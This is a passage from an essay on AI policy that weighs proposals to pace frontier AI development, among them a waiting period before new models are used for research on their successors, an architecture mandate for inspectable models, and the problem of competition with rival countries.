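The economic studies treat lost innovation as a harm, but many people who build AI now think slower progress could be beneficial. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement requested the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

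*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that autumn, goes further. It argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are far more informative, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. The follow-up essay in November proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

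The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei has said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In the forecasting model Gould and Bostock (2026) used for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was modest because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

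An architecture mandate might slow developers more than this. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a compute penalty of 8 to 14 times implies a delay of roughly 11 to 14 months, which is close to the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. The two estimates come from very different models, so the comparison is rough. Developers would also end the delay with models that are easier to inspect. But the length of the delay would be unpredictable, because it would shrink if developers found an inspectable design that needed less compute and could last indefinitely if they found none that worked at scale. A waiting period would better suit someone who wants a delay of a certain length, while someone who mainly wants to understand the models has more reason to accept the mandate's uncertainty.

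The main objection is that rivals would gain. Within one country, a law that binds every developer largely removes this problem, since nobody can overtake the others by ignoring the rule. The law may still favour whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. That is a good reason for governments to set the terms, but it does not show that slowing down is wrong.

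Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Abiri replies that leads in AI last only months, so a country gains little by giving up safety rules to protect one. But short leads could also be a reason to avoid such rules, since a rule that delayed development by a year would more than erase a lead of a few months. How much that matters depends on whether followers can keep up their speed after they catch up. They might slow down too, because copying a leader is easier than making new discoveries.

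Some supporters of a much longer slowdown accept that rivals limit what one country can do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Each side would need to check the other's compliance, and Amodei calls evaluators inside companies the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Such access would help an agreement even if it never led to a better model, and it would not require developers to change their architecture.
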